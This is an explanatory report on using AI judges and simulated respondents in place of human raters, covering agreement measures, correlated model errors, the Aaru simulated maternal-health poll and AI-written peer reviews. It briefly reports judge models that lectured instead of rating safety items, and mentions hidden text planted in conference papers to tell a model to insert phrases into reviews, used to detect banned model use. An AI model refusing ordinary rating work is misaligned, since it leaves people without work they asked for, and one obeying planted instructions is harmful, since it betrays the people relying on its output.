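# Replacing Human Raters with Simulated Ones: Risks and Safeguards

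## What simulated raters are and what they replace

A simulated rater is an AI system that provides ratings in place of a person. It may score a chatbot's answers, sort social media posts into hateful and harmless, grade an essay, or answer a questionnaire in an assigned role, such as a retired nurse. Most simulated raters today are large language models that follow written instructions. Developers use the ratings to compare and train AI systems, and researchers use them to label data.

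Suppose a user has missed a blood-pressure pill and asks a chatbot whether to take two the next day. The chatbot replies that one extra pill is usually harmless, and that the user should call a pharmacist if they feel dizzy. Of five people who rate the reply, three choose "safe" and two choose "unsafe". Those shares, 60% and 40%, are the item's *label distribution*. Most projects reduce them to a *gold label*, a single rating that the project treats as correct, which here is the majority's "safe". An item on which careful raters disagree, like this one, is a *borderline item*.

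A language model given the same reply and instructions returns one word, "safe". That matches the gold label, so any count of matches scores it as a success, but the output doesn't show that two of the five people objected or what they objected to. The model gives the same answer for a second reply that all five people call safe, so its data can't distinguish the two replies. A majority vote also discards the split, but the five human ratings are usually kept somewhere, and an analyst can go back to them. Running the model five times does not recover the split, because repeat runs measure how consistent the model is and provide little information about how people divide.

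The gold label is also less reliable than it looks. The *target population* is the group of people whose judgment the ratings should represent. If 60% of them would call the reply safe, a fresh panel of five would still produce a majority for "unsafe" about 32% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ground-truth illusion" for the habit of treating a pooled label as the one right answer.

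### The main kinds

| Kind | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | An item and a criterion or scoring guide, sometimes with a reference answer | A score, a label or a choice between answers, often with an explanation |
| Persona-prompted rater | The same, plus a description of a person or group | A rating in that person's or group's role |
| Panel of simulated annotators | One item, sent to several models, prompts or personas | Several ratings, or one combined rating |
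| Digital twin | An item, plus data about one real person, such as an interview | A prediction of that person's answer |
| Automated essay scorer | An essay and usually a marking scheme | A grade, sometimes with written reasons |

The judge model is the most common kind of simulated rater. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to prompt one. In pairwise comparison, the model sees a question and two answers, and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer alone. Reference-guided grading also gives the model a worked solution, which helps with mathematics. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems.

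Some judges give a score without writing any text. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, took the probability a model assigned to each digit from 1 to 5 and averaged the digits using those probabilities as weights, which gives fractional scores such as 3.7. The probabilities describe the model's uncertainty between digits, so they may not match the share of human raters who would choose each one, even though they resemble a label distribution.

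A *persona prompt* tells a model to answer as a described person or member of a group. Researchers call large batches of such answers "silicon samples". The literature review in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) reports that these samples approximate the distribution of survey answers within demographic subgroups. It also reports that agents built from interviews, which are close to digital twins, reproduce some survey responses and experimental results. Both findings concern surveys and experiments, so they don't establish that the same methods can be trusted for safety ratings or grades.

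Panels vary in how much their members interact. A study by He and colleagues tested two panels designed for software. In CodeVisionary, several agents each write a report with a score and then negotiate a consensus. SE-Jury merges separate verdicts from different judging strategies, all run on one underlying model. Both produce a single number, so neither restores the label distribution.

Keeping the separate votes would not necessarily restore it either. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners and 26 models marked Thai bar-exam essays. Each model gave a tier, a score in half-point steps and a written justification. All the raters agreed on the uncontested items, but on the contested ones the examiners split one to two. There, 22 of the 26 models sided with the pair and only one came near the lone examiner, so the models' votes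 alone would have shown an 85% consensus. Three examiners are too few to show how the profession as a whole would divide.

### Measuring agreement

*Inter-rater agreement* is how often raters agree, measured most simply as the share of items on which two ratings match. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives this formula for checking a judge model as a "virtual annotator". The measure is misleading when nearly every item deserves the same label, because two raters who almost always say "safe" will almost always match, regardless of what they read.

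Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ chance disagreement)

Suppose two raters label 100 chatbot replies. Both say "safe" on 88 and "unsafe" on 2, and they differ on the other 10. Raw agreement is 90%, so observed disagreement is 0.10. Chance disagreement is the probability that two ratings drawn at random from all 200 differ. Since 186 of the ratings are "safe" and 14 are "unsafe", that probability is 2 × 186 × 14 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.131. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10 ÷ 0.131, or about 0.24. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

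The low alpha reflects real disagreement about which replies were unsafe. At least one rater flagged 12 replies as unsafe, but both raters flagged only 2 of those. If the labels had been balanced, with 45 joint "safe" ratings, 45 joint "unsafe" ratings and the same 10 disagreements, alpha would have been 0.80. On ordered scales, alpha also accounts for the distance between ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

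The same gap appears in practice. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had 13 judge models mark trivia answers as correct or incorrect, a task on which people hardly disagree. One small model, Llama-3 8B, matched the human marks more than 80% of the time but reached only 0.59 on Scott's pi, a measure closely related to alpha. Even judges with raw agreement above 90% could give a system an overall score more than 10 points away from the human one.

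Alpha can also mislead when ratings are heavily skewed. He et al. looked at 85 commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes, on which six people had given identical ratings for how well the note explained the reason for the change. Against those ratings, Claude Opus 4.8 had an alpha of −0.03 and GPT-5.5 had 0.04. The models did disagree with the people, but alpha divides the observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance. When most ratings are the same, the expected disagreement is small, so a modest number of misses can lower alpha sharply. Alpha is best read alongside raw agreement and a count of the labels.

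### Why organisations replace people

People usually replace human raters with simulated ones to save money and time. Zheng and colleagues needed 58 people, mostly graduate students, to collect about 3,000 votes. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students rated 150 items, while six models rated all 5,497. Another reason, in content moderation, is that a model can read abusive material that would distress a person.

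Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, accept that models are generally cheaper but argue that the usual accounting leaves out crowdworkers' lost income, the energy the models consume, and the effect on research once cheap ratings become the norm. They point to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, which researchers once praised for the same low cost and scale but whose data quality later declined.

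The third attraction is repeatability, since a team can run the same model with the same prompt next month without recruiting anyone. But small changes in the setup can change the ratings. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same in only 65% of cases. Li and colleagues changed only the numerical range, asking for scores from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. On a measure where 1 means identical scores after rescaling, the models averaged 0.95 on toxicity but 0.74 on open-ended chatbot answers. Vendors also retrain and retire their models. Repeatable ratings can also be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a test of two small judges whose ratings were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel.

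### Why one agreement figure does not carry over

Much of the early confidence in judge models comes from one 2023 result. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another. In their test, six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions. On the first part, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time and two humans agreed 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% by chance.

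GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, whether or not ties were counted, but the headline figure depended on leaving them out. Doing so removed 36% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people, including those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Agreement ranged from 70% for chatbots of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The test covered helpfulness, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that it largely neglected safety.

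In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how well such a result generalizes. They compiled JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-rated items, and ran 11 models on it, in most cases with the instructions the human raters had received. The table gives Cohen's kappa for GPT-4o, the strongest model overall. Kappa, like alpha, corrects for chance agreement and can be interpreted in the same way. The human figure is the agreement between one rater and the group's pooled ratings, where the data allowed an estimate.

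| What the rater judges | GPT-4o | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer follows an instruction | 0.84 | – |
| The same, with deliberately misleading answers | 0.58 | – |
| Whether a summary is factually consistent | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 0.49 | – |
| Safety of replies to medical questions | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (the DICES-990 dataset) | −0.24 | 0.27 |

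A team that validated GPT-4o on instruction following and then used it to rate conversation safety would have gone from very good agreement to worse than chance. Refusals explain part of the weakness on safety. Some models lectured instead of rating, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced the missing ratings with random labels, which pulls kappa towards zero but cannot explain a clearly negative value. People also disagreed a great deal about those conversations, so even an excellent rater had limited room to score well.

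These were 2024 models, but He and colleagues found that newer ones also fell short of human raters on three software tasks. They compared Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with a held-out human, scoring each person in turn against the rest of the panel. The models did significantly worse in all nine overall comparisons. GPT-5.5's alpha ranged from −0.01 on the conciseness of code summaries to 0.60 on whether commit messages explain their reasons.

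How well models agree with human raters can depend on the criterion alone. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) kept the answers, the five judge models and the three human raters the same across criteria, using questions in eight Indian languages. Where the criterion had a checkable answer, the models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another. On two criteria that were more subjective, the figure fell to 58% and 66%. Averaging over tasks hides this kind of drop. Li and colleagues found pooled agreement of 0.853 between models and people, but agreement was 0.905 on judging whether sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 on the question set that Zheng and colleagues introduced. Each source had only 25 items, so these values are rough.

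Agreement also depends on which people supply the ratings. Narayanan compared one model judge's scores for 1,600 news summaries with two sets of human ratings and found a correlation of 0.55 with experts and 0.04 with crowdworkers. But JUDGE-BENCH found that models agreed more with non-experts on average, so it isn't safe to assume that a model will agree more with one group than the other.

Judge models do work well on some tasks. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable chatbot behaviour, raters decided whether a reply committed one specified violation. The judge model agreed with people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), compared with 88.9% (kappa 0.76) between people. This is a good result on 90 items, and it supports using the judge for that narrow yes-or-no question. Any other use needs its own *replacement test*, a statistical check that the simulated rater can take a person's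 place without an unacceptable loss of agreement.

### Three risks

One risk is that readers mistake simulated ratings for human ones. A column headed "rating" looks the same whether people or models produced the ratings, and "92% rated this safe" sounds like a fact about people. Substitution also carries risks beyond inaccuracy. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models simulate human behaviour, warns that it can deprive marginalised communities of the chance to shape decisions that affect them.

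A second problem is that the ratings misrepresent doubtful cases, often because models settle on one reading where people hold several. One model may rate the pill reply as plainly safe and another as plainly unsafe. Adding an "ambiguous" label helps only somewhat. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, GPT-4o had that option and reached a kappa of 0.64 with human annotators. Giving partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", raised the kappa only to 0.67, so near misses accounted for little of the disagreement.

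The third is a skewed *downstream decision*, meaning a choice someone makes based on the ratings, such as which model to release or what grade a student gets. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) compared judge models with medical specialists as raters of clinical AI tools. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on the best tool but ordered the rest differently, and GPT-5.5's rankings correlated negatively with the specialists', at −0.2. The judges also reported wider margins between tools than the specialists did. A hospital using the judges' ratings might have chosen well if it bought the top tool, but it could easily have bought the wrong one if it had to settle for its second or third choice, for example because of price.

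## Keeping simulated ratings from being taken for human ones

On March 19, 2026, the news site Axios published *Olivia Walton* (2026), a story about deaths in pregnancy and childbirth in the United States. The story reported that "a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses". This finding came from Aaru, a New York company that simulates survey respondents with language models. The story did not mention at first that Aaru had interviewed nobody.

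### Where the label went missing

The nonprofit Heartland Forward commissioned the research and disclosed the simulation where most readers would miss it. Its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) uses percentages to describe "Americans" and "respondents" throughout. Only a box at the end explains that Aaru works by "simulating thousands of individuals" from demographic and behavioural data.

In its press release, Heartland Forward (2026) again called the work a poll and announced that Americans were united on the issue. A note near the end described a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". Someone who read the note could still conclude that real adults had answered questions.

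After criticism, Axios added an editor's note that it had updated the story "to note that Aaru is an AI simulation research firm", and it put the same description next to Aaru's name. But the corrected sentence still reports what "a majority of people" trust. Twelve days later, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) dropped the description altogether and credited the nonprofit with the finding that 88% of Americans see maternal mortality as a serious issue, a number that came from the same simulation.

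The claim also changed from one about trusted messengers on maternal health to one about trust in one's own doctor. Heartland Forward's figures for trusted messengers were 52.6% for physicians and 52.1% for nurses. Both are bare majorities that would disappear if the figures were three points too high.

A stranger result is that nearly 60% of "respondents" reported that they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth. The press release described these respondents as Americans. Simulated respondents have no pregnancies or relatives, so the 60% is a model's estimate of how common the experience is, but readers took it as reports from real people.

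### The dispute over simulated polls

Heartland Forward's results document also argues for Aaru's method, saying that a simulation can cover many more kinds of people than the small sample an ordinary poll reaches, and that it avoids tired respondents and the influence of an interviewer. Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) reported that Aaru's simulation came within 371 votes of the result in a New York Democratic primary.

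An AI agent can make up for a model's outdated knowledge by reading the news its demographic group reads before it responds, according to work published by Harvard's Ash Center. In *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), Joseph Wright, whose start-up Semilattice builds simulations, says the label "synthetic" unfairly suggests "fake". He expects the public to come to trust simulations the way it trusts weather forecasts, by seeing them turn out right.

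The weather comparison is a fair standard, but the maternal health results didn't meet it. An election forecast can be checked against the count, whereas Heartland Forward described Aaru's data as "exceptionally accurate" without comparing any of these answers with answers from people. Removing interviewers doesn't remove bias either. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A*, Courtney Kennedy, who leads its work on methods, notes that AI estimates tend to stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

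In a New York Times essay, *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, Weatherby and Recht called the findings "made up", which seems too strong for a model that draws on real data. FiftyPlusOne, a website that averages polls, makes a more careful objection (50+1, 2026). It accepts that simulations can be useful and may come close to real opinion, but argues that they predict what people would say, while a poll measures what people do say, and better accuracy would not remove that difference.

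FiftyPlusOne therefore excludes simulated polls, and hybrids that mix real and simulated respondents, from its averages and forecasts. It also has a statistical reason. Averaging polls helps because different pollsters make partly different mistakes, but simulations often draw on the same text and the same earlier polls.

*How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work* (Deane, 2026) sets out Pew's policy for its own research. Only real people answer its surveys, and Pew does not use AI to create or model public opinion. Its researchers may use AI to sort people's written answers into categories, which FiftyPlusOne's policy doesn't address. Pew promises to describe any meaningful use of AI in the report's methodology section.

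Sorting answers is a rating task, so a Pew report can contain simulated ratings of human answers. Simulating the ratings is much less serious than simulating the answers. Still, readers can easily skip a methodology section, as the Axios case showed, so a percentage that depends on a model's sorting should have a label beside it. Neither policy includes wording for an organisation that does publish simulated ratings.

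### "Human" ratings that a model wrote

The reverse error happens when a person submits a model's judgment as their own. The best evidence comes from peer review, in which researchers score one another's papers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, publishes its reviews, so outsiders can examine them. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran a detector on the reviews for the 2026 conference. The detector classified 15,899 of them (21%) as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI involvement in over half.

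Emi's company sells the detector, which is a reason for caution. But when Emi ran it on reviews from 2022, it classed none as fully AI-generated, so the 21% is unlikely to be the result of many false alarms. ICLR (2025) let reviewers use models if they disclosed any use and took responsibility for the output.

Bans don't work reliably either. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) examines ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, where some reviewers worked under a complete ban. Estimates of how many broke the ban vary widely with the method.

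| Evidence of model use under the ban | Share |
|---|---|
| Reviews containing phrases that hidden text in the paper told a model to insert | about 1.5% |
| Reviewers who admitted using a model in an anonymous survey | 22.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram's detector classed as AI-generated or mixed | about 48% |

The hidden text catches only reviewers who give the file to a model and keep the planted phrases in the review. The survey had 1,486 volunteers and excluded people the conference had already caught. The detector can flag a review that a person wrote and a model polished. Users of the ratings need to know in how many reviews a model chose the score, and none of these methods measures that.

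AI-written reviews tend to be more generous than human-written ones. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared about 9,000 human-written and 9,000 AI-written ICLR reviews and found average scores of 4.13 and 4.43, respectively. Emi takes a similar gap as evidence that reviewers let AI judge the paper as well as write the review. That may be right, but the gap could also arise because generous or hurried reviewers are more likely to use a model.

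Kim and colleagues used a randomised comparison, which avoids this problem. The average paper score was almost the same whether reviewers were allowed to use models to understand papers and polish text (3.32) or banned from using them (3.31). This is reassuring about limited help but provides little evidence about fully generated reviews, which both policies prohibited.

Simulated and human ratings can also have similar averages but reflect different judgments. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with people's. They also found that, among 8,015 ICLR papers with at least one human and one AI review, the average human score ranked a randomly chosen accepted paper above a randomly chosen rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average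 AI score. However, the people deciding could see the reviews, so this partly measures which reviews influenced them.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI reviews beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. If they are right, a conference can commission AI reviews openly, as AAAI-26 did when it added one labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. Undisclosed AI reviews would still be a problem, because an editor who believes that three people have read a paper may have one person's opinion and two outputs from similar models.

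There is much less evidence on crowdworkers and paid survey-takers. Key reports that survey respondents use language models to speed up their answers, but gives no rate. Kennedy calculates that someone running five automated accounts, each completing 200 one-dollar surveys a day, could make $30,000 a month. Pew selects its panel at random from home addresses and limits how often members take part, so the same cheating would earn about $22.

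Screening helps only partly. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested three ways to remove bogus respondents from a survey of 11,114 US adults, and none reliably solved the problem. Matching people to voter records increased error because it removed genuine respondents. The survey dates from November 2024 and covers bogus answers of all kinds, so it doesn't give a rate of AI use. The ICLR figure can't supply that rate either, because writing a long review is very different from clicking a label. A team buying crowd ratings should treat the rate of AI use as unknown until it has evidence about its own raters.

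### What hidden model ratings do to a reference sample

A team tests a simulated rater against a *reference sample*, a set of items rated by people from the target population. If models produced some of those ratings, the team is partly testing one model against another.

Suppose two people agree on 75% of items, a judge model agrees with a person on 70%, and two models agree with each other on 90%. The judge is five points worse than a person. Now suppose that a model secretly wrote a fifth of the "human" ratings, spread at random. The judge's measured agreement becomes

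0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 90% = 74%

The human benchmark changes too. Of all pairs of "human" ratings, 64% still come from two people, 32% from a person and a model, and 4% from two models:

0.64 × 75% + 0.32 × 70% + 0.04 × 90% = 74%

The five-point gap has disappeared, although the judge is no better than before. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the same fifth would contaminate it.

Some datasets openly use reference labels written by models. *RoPoLL* (2026) points out that GPT-4 wrote the labels for UltraFeedback, a collection of rated chatbot answers. A judge that does well against those labels agrees with GPT-4, but its agreement with people remains untested. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, avoided a newer benchmark, RewardBench 2, because models had supplied some of its gold labels.

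### Why 500 simulated raters are not 500 people

Even when simulated ratings are correctly labelled, a large number of them can mislead, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that the raters share. Averaging reduces error when raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out.

Suppose each of *n* raters has an error with variance *s*². If the errors are independent, the variance of their average is *s*²/*n*. If every pair of errors has a correlation of *r*, the variance is *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would be equally precise:

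effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For 500 raters with a correlation of 0.5, the result is 500 ÷ 250.5, or about 2. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r* but never exceeds it.

| Correlation between errors | Effective number from 500 raters | Limit with any number of raters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | none |
| 0.01 | 83 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.39 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

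Kohli measured the 0.39 correlation by having nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. Kohli treated the human majority as correct, recorded where each model went wrong, and calculated how strongly the errors correlated between models. The nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent raters. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent raters of the same accuracy would almost never be wrong when they all agreed.

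People's errors also overlap, because some items are hard for everyone, but they overlap less than the models' errors do. Kohli estimated an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human panels. Some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings.

Using models from different companies only partly reduces the correlation between judges. The most strongly correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which tested judges on e-commerce data, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, and its 21 judge configurations counted as only about 2.6 independent judges. Persona prompts might lower the correlation, but Kohli didn't test them, so a team that relies on them should measure their effect.

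A panel can still be worth using. The one in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members, although Kohli's did no better than its best single model. But it is a mistake to treat the number of models in a panel as a sample size.

If 500 simulated raters judge the missed-pill reply and 300 of them return "safe", the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), or about 4 points. Someone could report that 60% of raters, plus or minus 4 points, find the reply safe, which looks like a secure majority. With an effective number of 2, the same formula gives plus or minus 68 points. The formula isn't valid for so small a sample, so nobody should publish that margin either, but it shows how little the 500 ratings establish.

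A margin of error is also valid only for raters drawn at random from a population, which simulated raters are not. FiftyPlusOne points out that increasing a simulated poll from 500 respondents to 50,000 produces more draws from the same model but no new information about the public.

We can't estimate *r* from the simulated ratings alone. If 500 simulated raters all rate the reply as safe, they may all be right or all be making the same mistake. Estimating *r* requires human ratings of many items, and Kohli's estimates stabilized at about 200 items.

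### Recording the source of every rating

The safeguard is a source record attached to each rating when someone first stores it. Adding it later means guessing.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Source | Person, model, person assisted by a model, or unknown |
| Model | Exact name and version |
| Prompt | The full text or a permanent reference to it, including any persona |
| Run | Which of how many repeat runs |
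| Assistance | What the model did for the person: explained the item, polished the wording or suggested a rating |
| Evidence | Whether the rater declared the source, software logged it or a detector inferred it |

The "unknown" option is needed because people usually assume a rating came from a person. The assistance field follows ICML's looser review policy, which let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. A rating is still human if a model only fixed the grammar, but it may not be if the model suggested a score, since people often defer to a score they see.

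Most records of where ratings came from are lost when someone calculates an average. A spreadsheet of 500 labelled rows becomes "60%" on a slide. Any total should therefore include the number of people, models and runs behind it, such as "60% safe; 0 people, 1 model, 500 runs". Human and simulated ratings should be in separately named columns, and a gold label that combines three people's votes with two models' votes should be marked as mixed.

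The record can't prove that a person did the work. More than a fifth of the surveyed ICML reviewers under the ban admitted breaking it, and the record would have listed all of them as "person". The evidence field at least shows which entries depend on someone's word.

The final step is the sentence that readers see. Consider this one:

> Rated by 500 evaluators, 60% of whom found the reply safe (margin of error ±4 points).

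If one model produced all the ratings, an accurate version would be:

> One language model (name, version) rated the reply 500 times under different persona prompts and returned "safe" in 300 runs. No people rated the reply, and the result has no margin of error for human opinion.

The Axios sentence needs the same treatment: "In a simulation by Aaru, 52.6% of AI-generated respondents expressed trust in physicians on maternal health; Aaru interviewed no people." The word "simulation" belongs in the same sentence as the number because others will copy that sentence without the footnote.

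## Deciding whose judgment to match and collecting it

When a rating's source is labeled accurately, readers know that a model produced it, but not whether people would have given the same rating. To find out, a team has to compare the model's ratings with people's. It must first decide which people to ask and which properties of their ratings the model should reproduce.

### Shared judgment or spread of views

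Some projects need the *shared signal*, the judgment that remains once individual raters' errors average out. Others need the *spread of views*, or how judgments differ across the population.

For checking whether a news summary contradicts its article, the target should be the judgment raters share, because the text determines the answer. A rater who misses the contradiction has made a mistake, and pooling several ratings usually gets closer to the truth. A study of whether the public finds a joke offensive should instead capture the spread of opinions. If 30% of people find the joke offensive, they haven't misread it, and the study should report that percentage as its result.

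A team that confuses these aims may treat a difference of opinion as error and give the joke a gold label of "inoffensive". A content filter trained on that label will let through jokes that three people in ten object to, and the label doesn't record their objection. A team can also treat error as opinion. If one checker in five skims the article and misses the contradiction, the team reports that 20% of raters consider the summary accurate, then marks down a simulated rater for catching the contradiction every time.

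The missed-pill reply involves both. Whether one extra tablet is dangerous is a medical question with better and worse answers, but patients may reasonably differ on whether the wording is too relaxed. It's better to ask about these separately than to collect one "safe or unsafe" rating and argue afterwards about what the disagreement meant.

The aim also determines how to score a simulated rater. If 60% of people call the reply safe, a rater that always returns "safe" matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. A rater that returns "safe" on a random 60% of its runs reproduces the spread exactly, but it matches a random person only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. So counting matches favours the rater that never gives the minority's answer. A team that wants to reproduce the spread should compare the simulated rater's share of "safe" answers with the share among people. On that measure,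 the constant rater is off by 40 percentage points and the varying one has no error.

### Naming the target population

A useful description of the target population is specific enough to recruit from. For the pill reply, there are at least three candidates. Chatbot users can show whether ordinary readers would understand and follow the advice. Pharmacists can judge whether it is correct. Older patients who take several medicines would suffer most if it were wrong, and they may notice dangers that other users miss.

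The decision that the ratings will support should determine whose judgment to match. A team deciding whether the advice is medically sound needs pharmacists, and a large sample of users can't replace them. Many teams use crowdworkers because they are easy to hire, then describe the result as what "people" think. The choice of raters can make a large difference. For example, the scores from Narayanan's judge model tracked experts' scores far better than crowdworkers' scores.

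Even with the right population, a simulated rater can match the average judgment and still misrepresent a group's judgments. In this invented example, older users object to the pill reply far more often than younger users do.

| Users | Share of all users | People who say "unsafe" | Simulated rater's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 80% | 30% | 40% | +10 points |
| 65 and over | 20% | 80% | 40% | −40 points |
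| All | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0 |

The total is exactly right because a small error for a large group cancels a large error for a small one. A team that saw only the bottom row would have no reason to worry, even though four in five older users called the reply unsafe. Any replacement test therefore needs a separate result for each group that matters.

### How simulated respondents misjudge groups

Much of the evidence on group errors comes from simulated surveys, because surveys routinely record who gave each answer. This is indirect evidence about raters, since reporting one's own opinion is a different task from judging a chatbot's reply.

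Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has run several of these tests. It has a commercial reason to find that simulations fall short, but it describes its methods in detail. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports its most ambitious attempt, which started with anonymous records of 1,000 adults from US census data. The researchers used about 15,000 real interviews to predict each person's party, ideology and past vote, then asked GPT-5.4 for the probability that the person would choose each answer to 16 questions.

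The simulated totals differed from the survey results by 6.6 percentage points on average. The errors were small on the most politically predictable questions, at 2.1 points for approval of President Trump and 1.8 for voting intention for Congress, which is close to what a repeat poll of 1,000 people would give. The error was 12.8 points on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, as one would expect when the simulated people make the same mistakes.

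Within party groups the errors were much larger.

| Group | Average error |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 6.6 points |
| Independents | 10.4 points |
| Republicans | 11.7 points |
| Democrats | 13.8 points |

The simulated Republicans didn't lean far enough to the right, and the simulated Democrats didn't lean far enough to the left. These opposite errors partly cancel in the total, as in the pill example.

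Pew Research Center also tested digital twins and found that synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults (Chapekis, Lau and colleagues, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, 2026). Pew isn't neutral either, since it holds that measuring public opinion requires speaking to the public. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), reports that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, whereas Verasight's simulation made the parties look too similar.

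The way a team asks for answers may explain part of this disagreement. A model that has to pick one answer for each member of a group may pick the majority's answer every time, turning 70% agreement into 100%. Morris and colleagues asked for probabilities, which let the model spread its answer across the options. They also predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, so some of their simulated people may have combined traits that rarely occur together, such as Republican loyalty and a Democratic vote. There is no direct evidence for either explanation. But the disagreement means that no standard correction, such as pushing groups further apart, will work for every simulated rater. A team has to measure the direction of the error in its own setup.

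Small groups are a particular problem because simulation looks most attractive when real members are hard to find and a persona prompt costs almost nothing. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026), a working draft, compared 18 models with a large US election survey and found that they performed substantially worse for less common groups, such as Black Republicans. The models relied heavily on party stereotypes, which are least informative about people who don't fit them. The draft also found that listing the same facts about each person in a different order could move the overall estimates by ten points or more. Passing a test with one persona prompt therefore doesn't show that a simulated rater would pass with another.

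### Missing doubt and missing answers

Simulated respondents also rarely answer "don't know." In Verasight's first study, GPT-4o-mini answered for 1,500 real survey respondents, using a description of each person's traits. On a question about limiting local zoning rules to allow more homes, the model put the wrong side in the lead and gave essentially no "don't know" answers. Even the best model in that study almost never gave that answer, although about 3% of people did, according to an extract in Briefly's *Real polling asks real people, unlike synthetic sampling*.

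In a rating task, even an undecided three per cent can matter, because they may be the people who noticed that the pill reply has no question about which medicine the user takes. People in the reference sample should therefore have a "can't tell" option, since forcing a choice hides doubt among people as well as models.

Simulated respondents had even more trouble with checklists. In *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, Morris and Leff (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the traits of 2,000 US adults and compared its answers with theirs. On questions that allowed several answers, the model never chose 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of people had selected. A simulated rater asked to tick every fault in a reply might likewise skip whole categories of fault, and an overall agreement score might not reveal the omission.

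On the 52 questions with a single answer, the average error was 14.5 points. It was 12.1 on politics but 23.4 on health care, and it reached 30 points on whether people had personally received inadequate medical care. This simulation used only demographic and political traits, which reveal little about someone's experience with doctors. These errors suggest that simulating patients as raters of health advice may not work well.

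Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares synthetic data and real polls with the actual results of 14 Senate races, so it doesn't rely on the company's own surveys as the standard of truth. Synthetic data missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points and same-day polling averages missed it by 6.4, on a measure that gives extra weight to large misses. The real polls did better but still had sizable errors, and 14 races are too few to establish which method is more accurate.

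### Whether more personal data helps

The studies above mostly used short profiles. Digital twins are supposed to do better because they draw on much more information about each person, but the two largest tests reached different conclusions.

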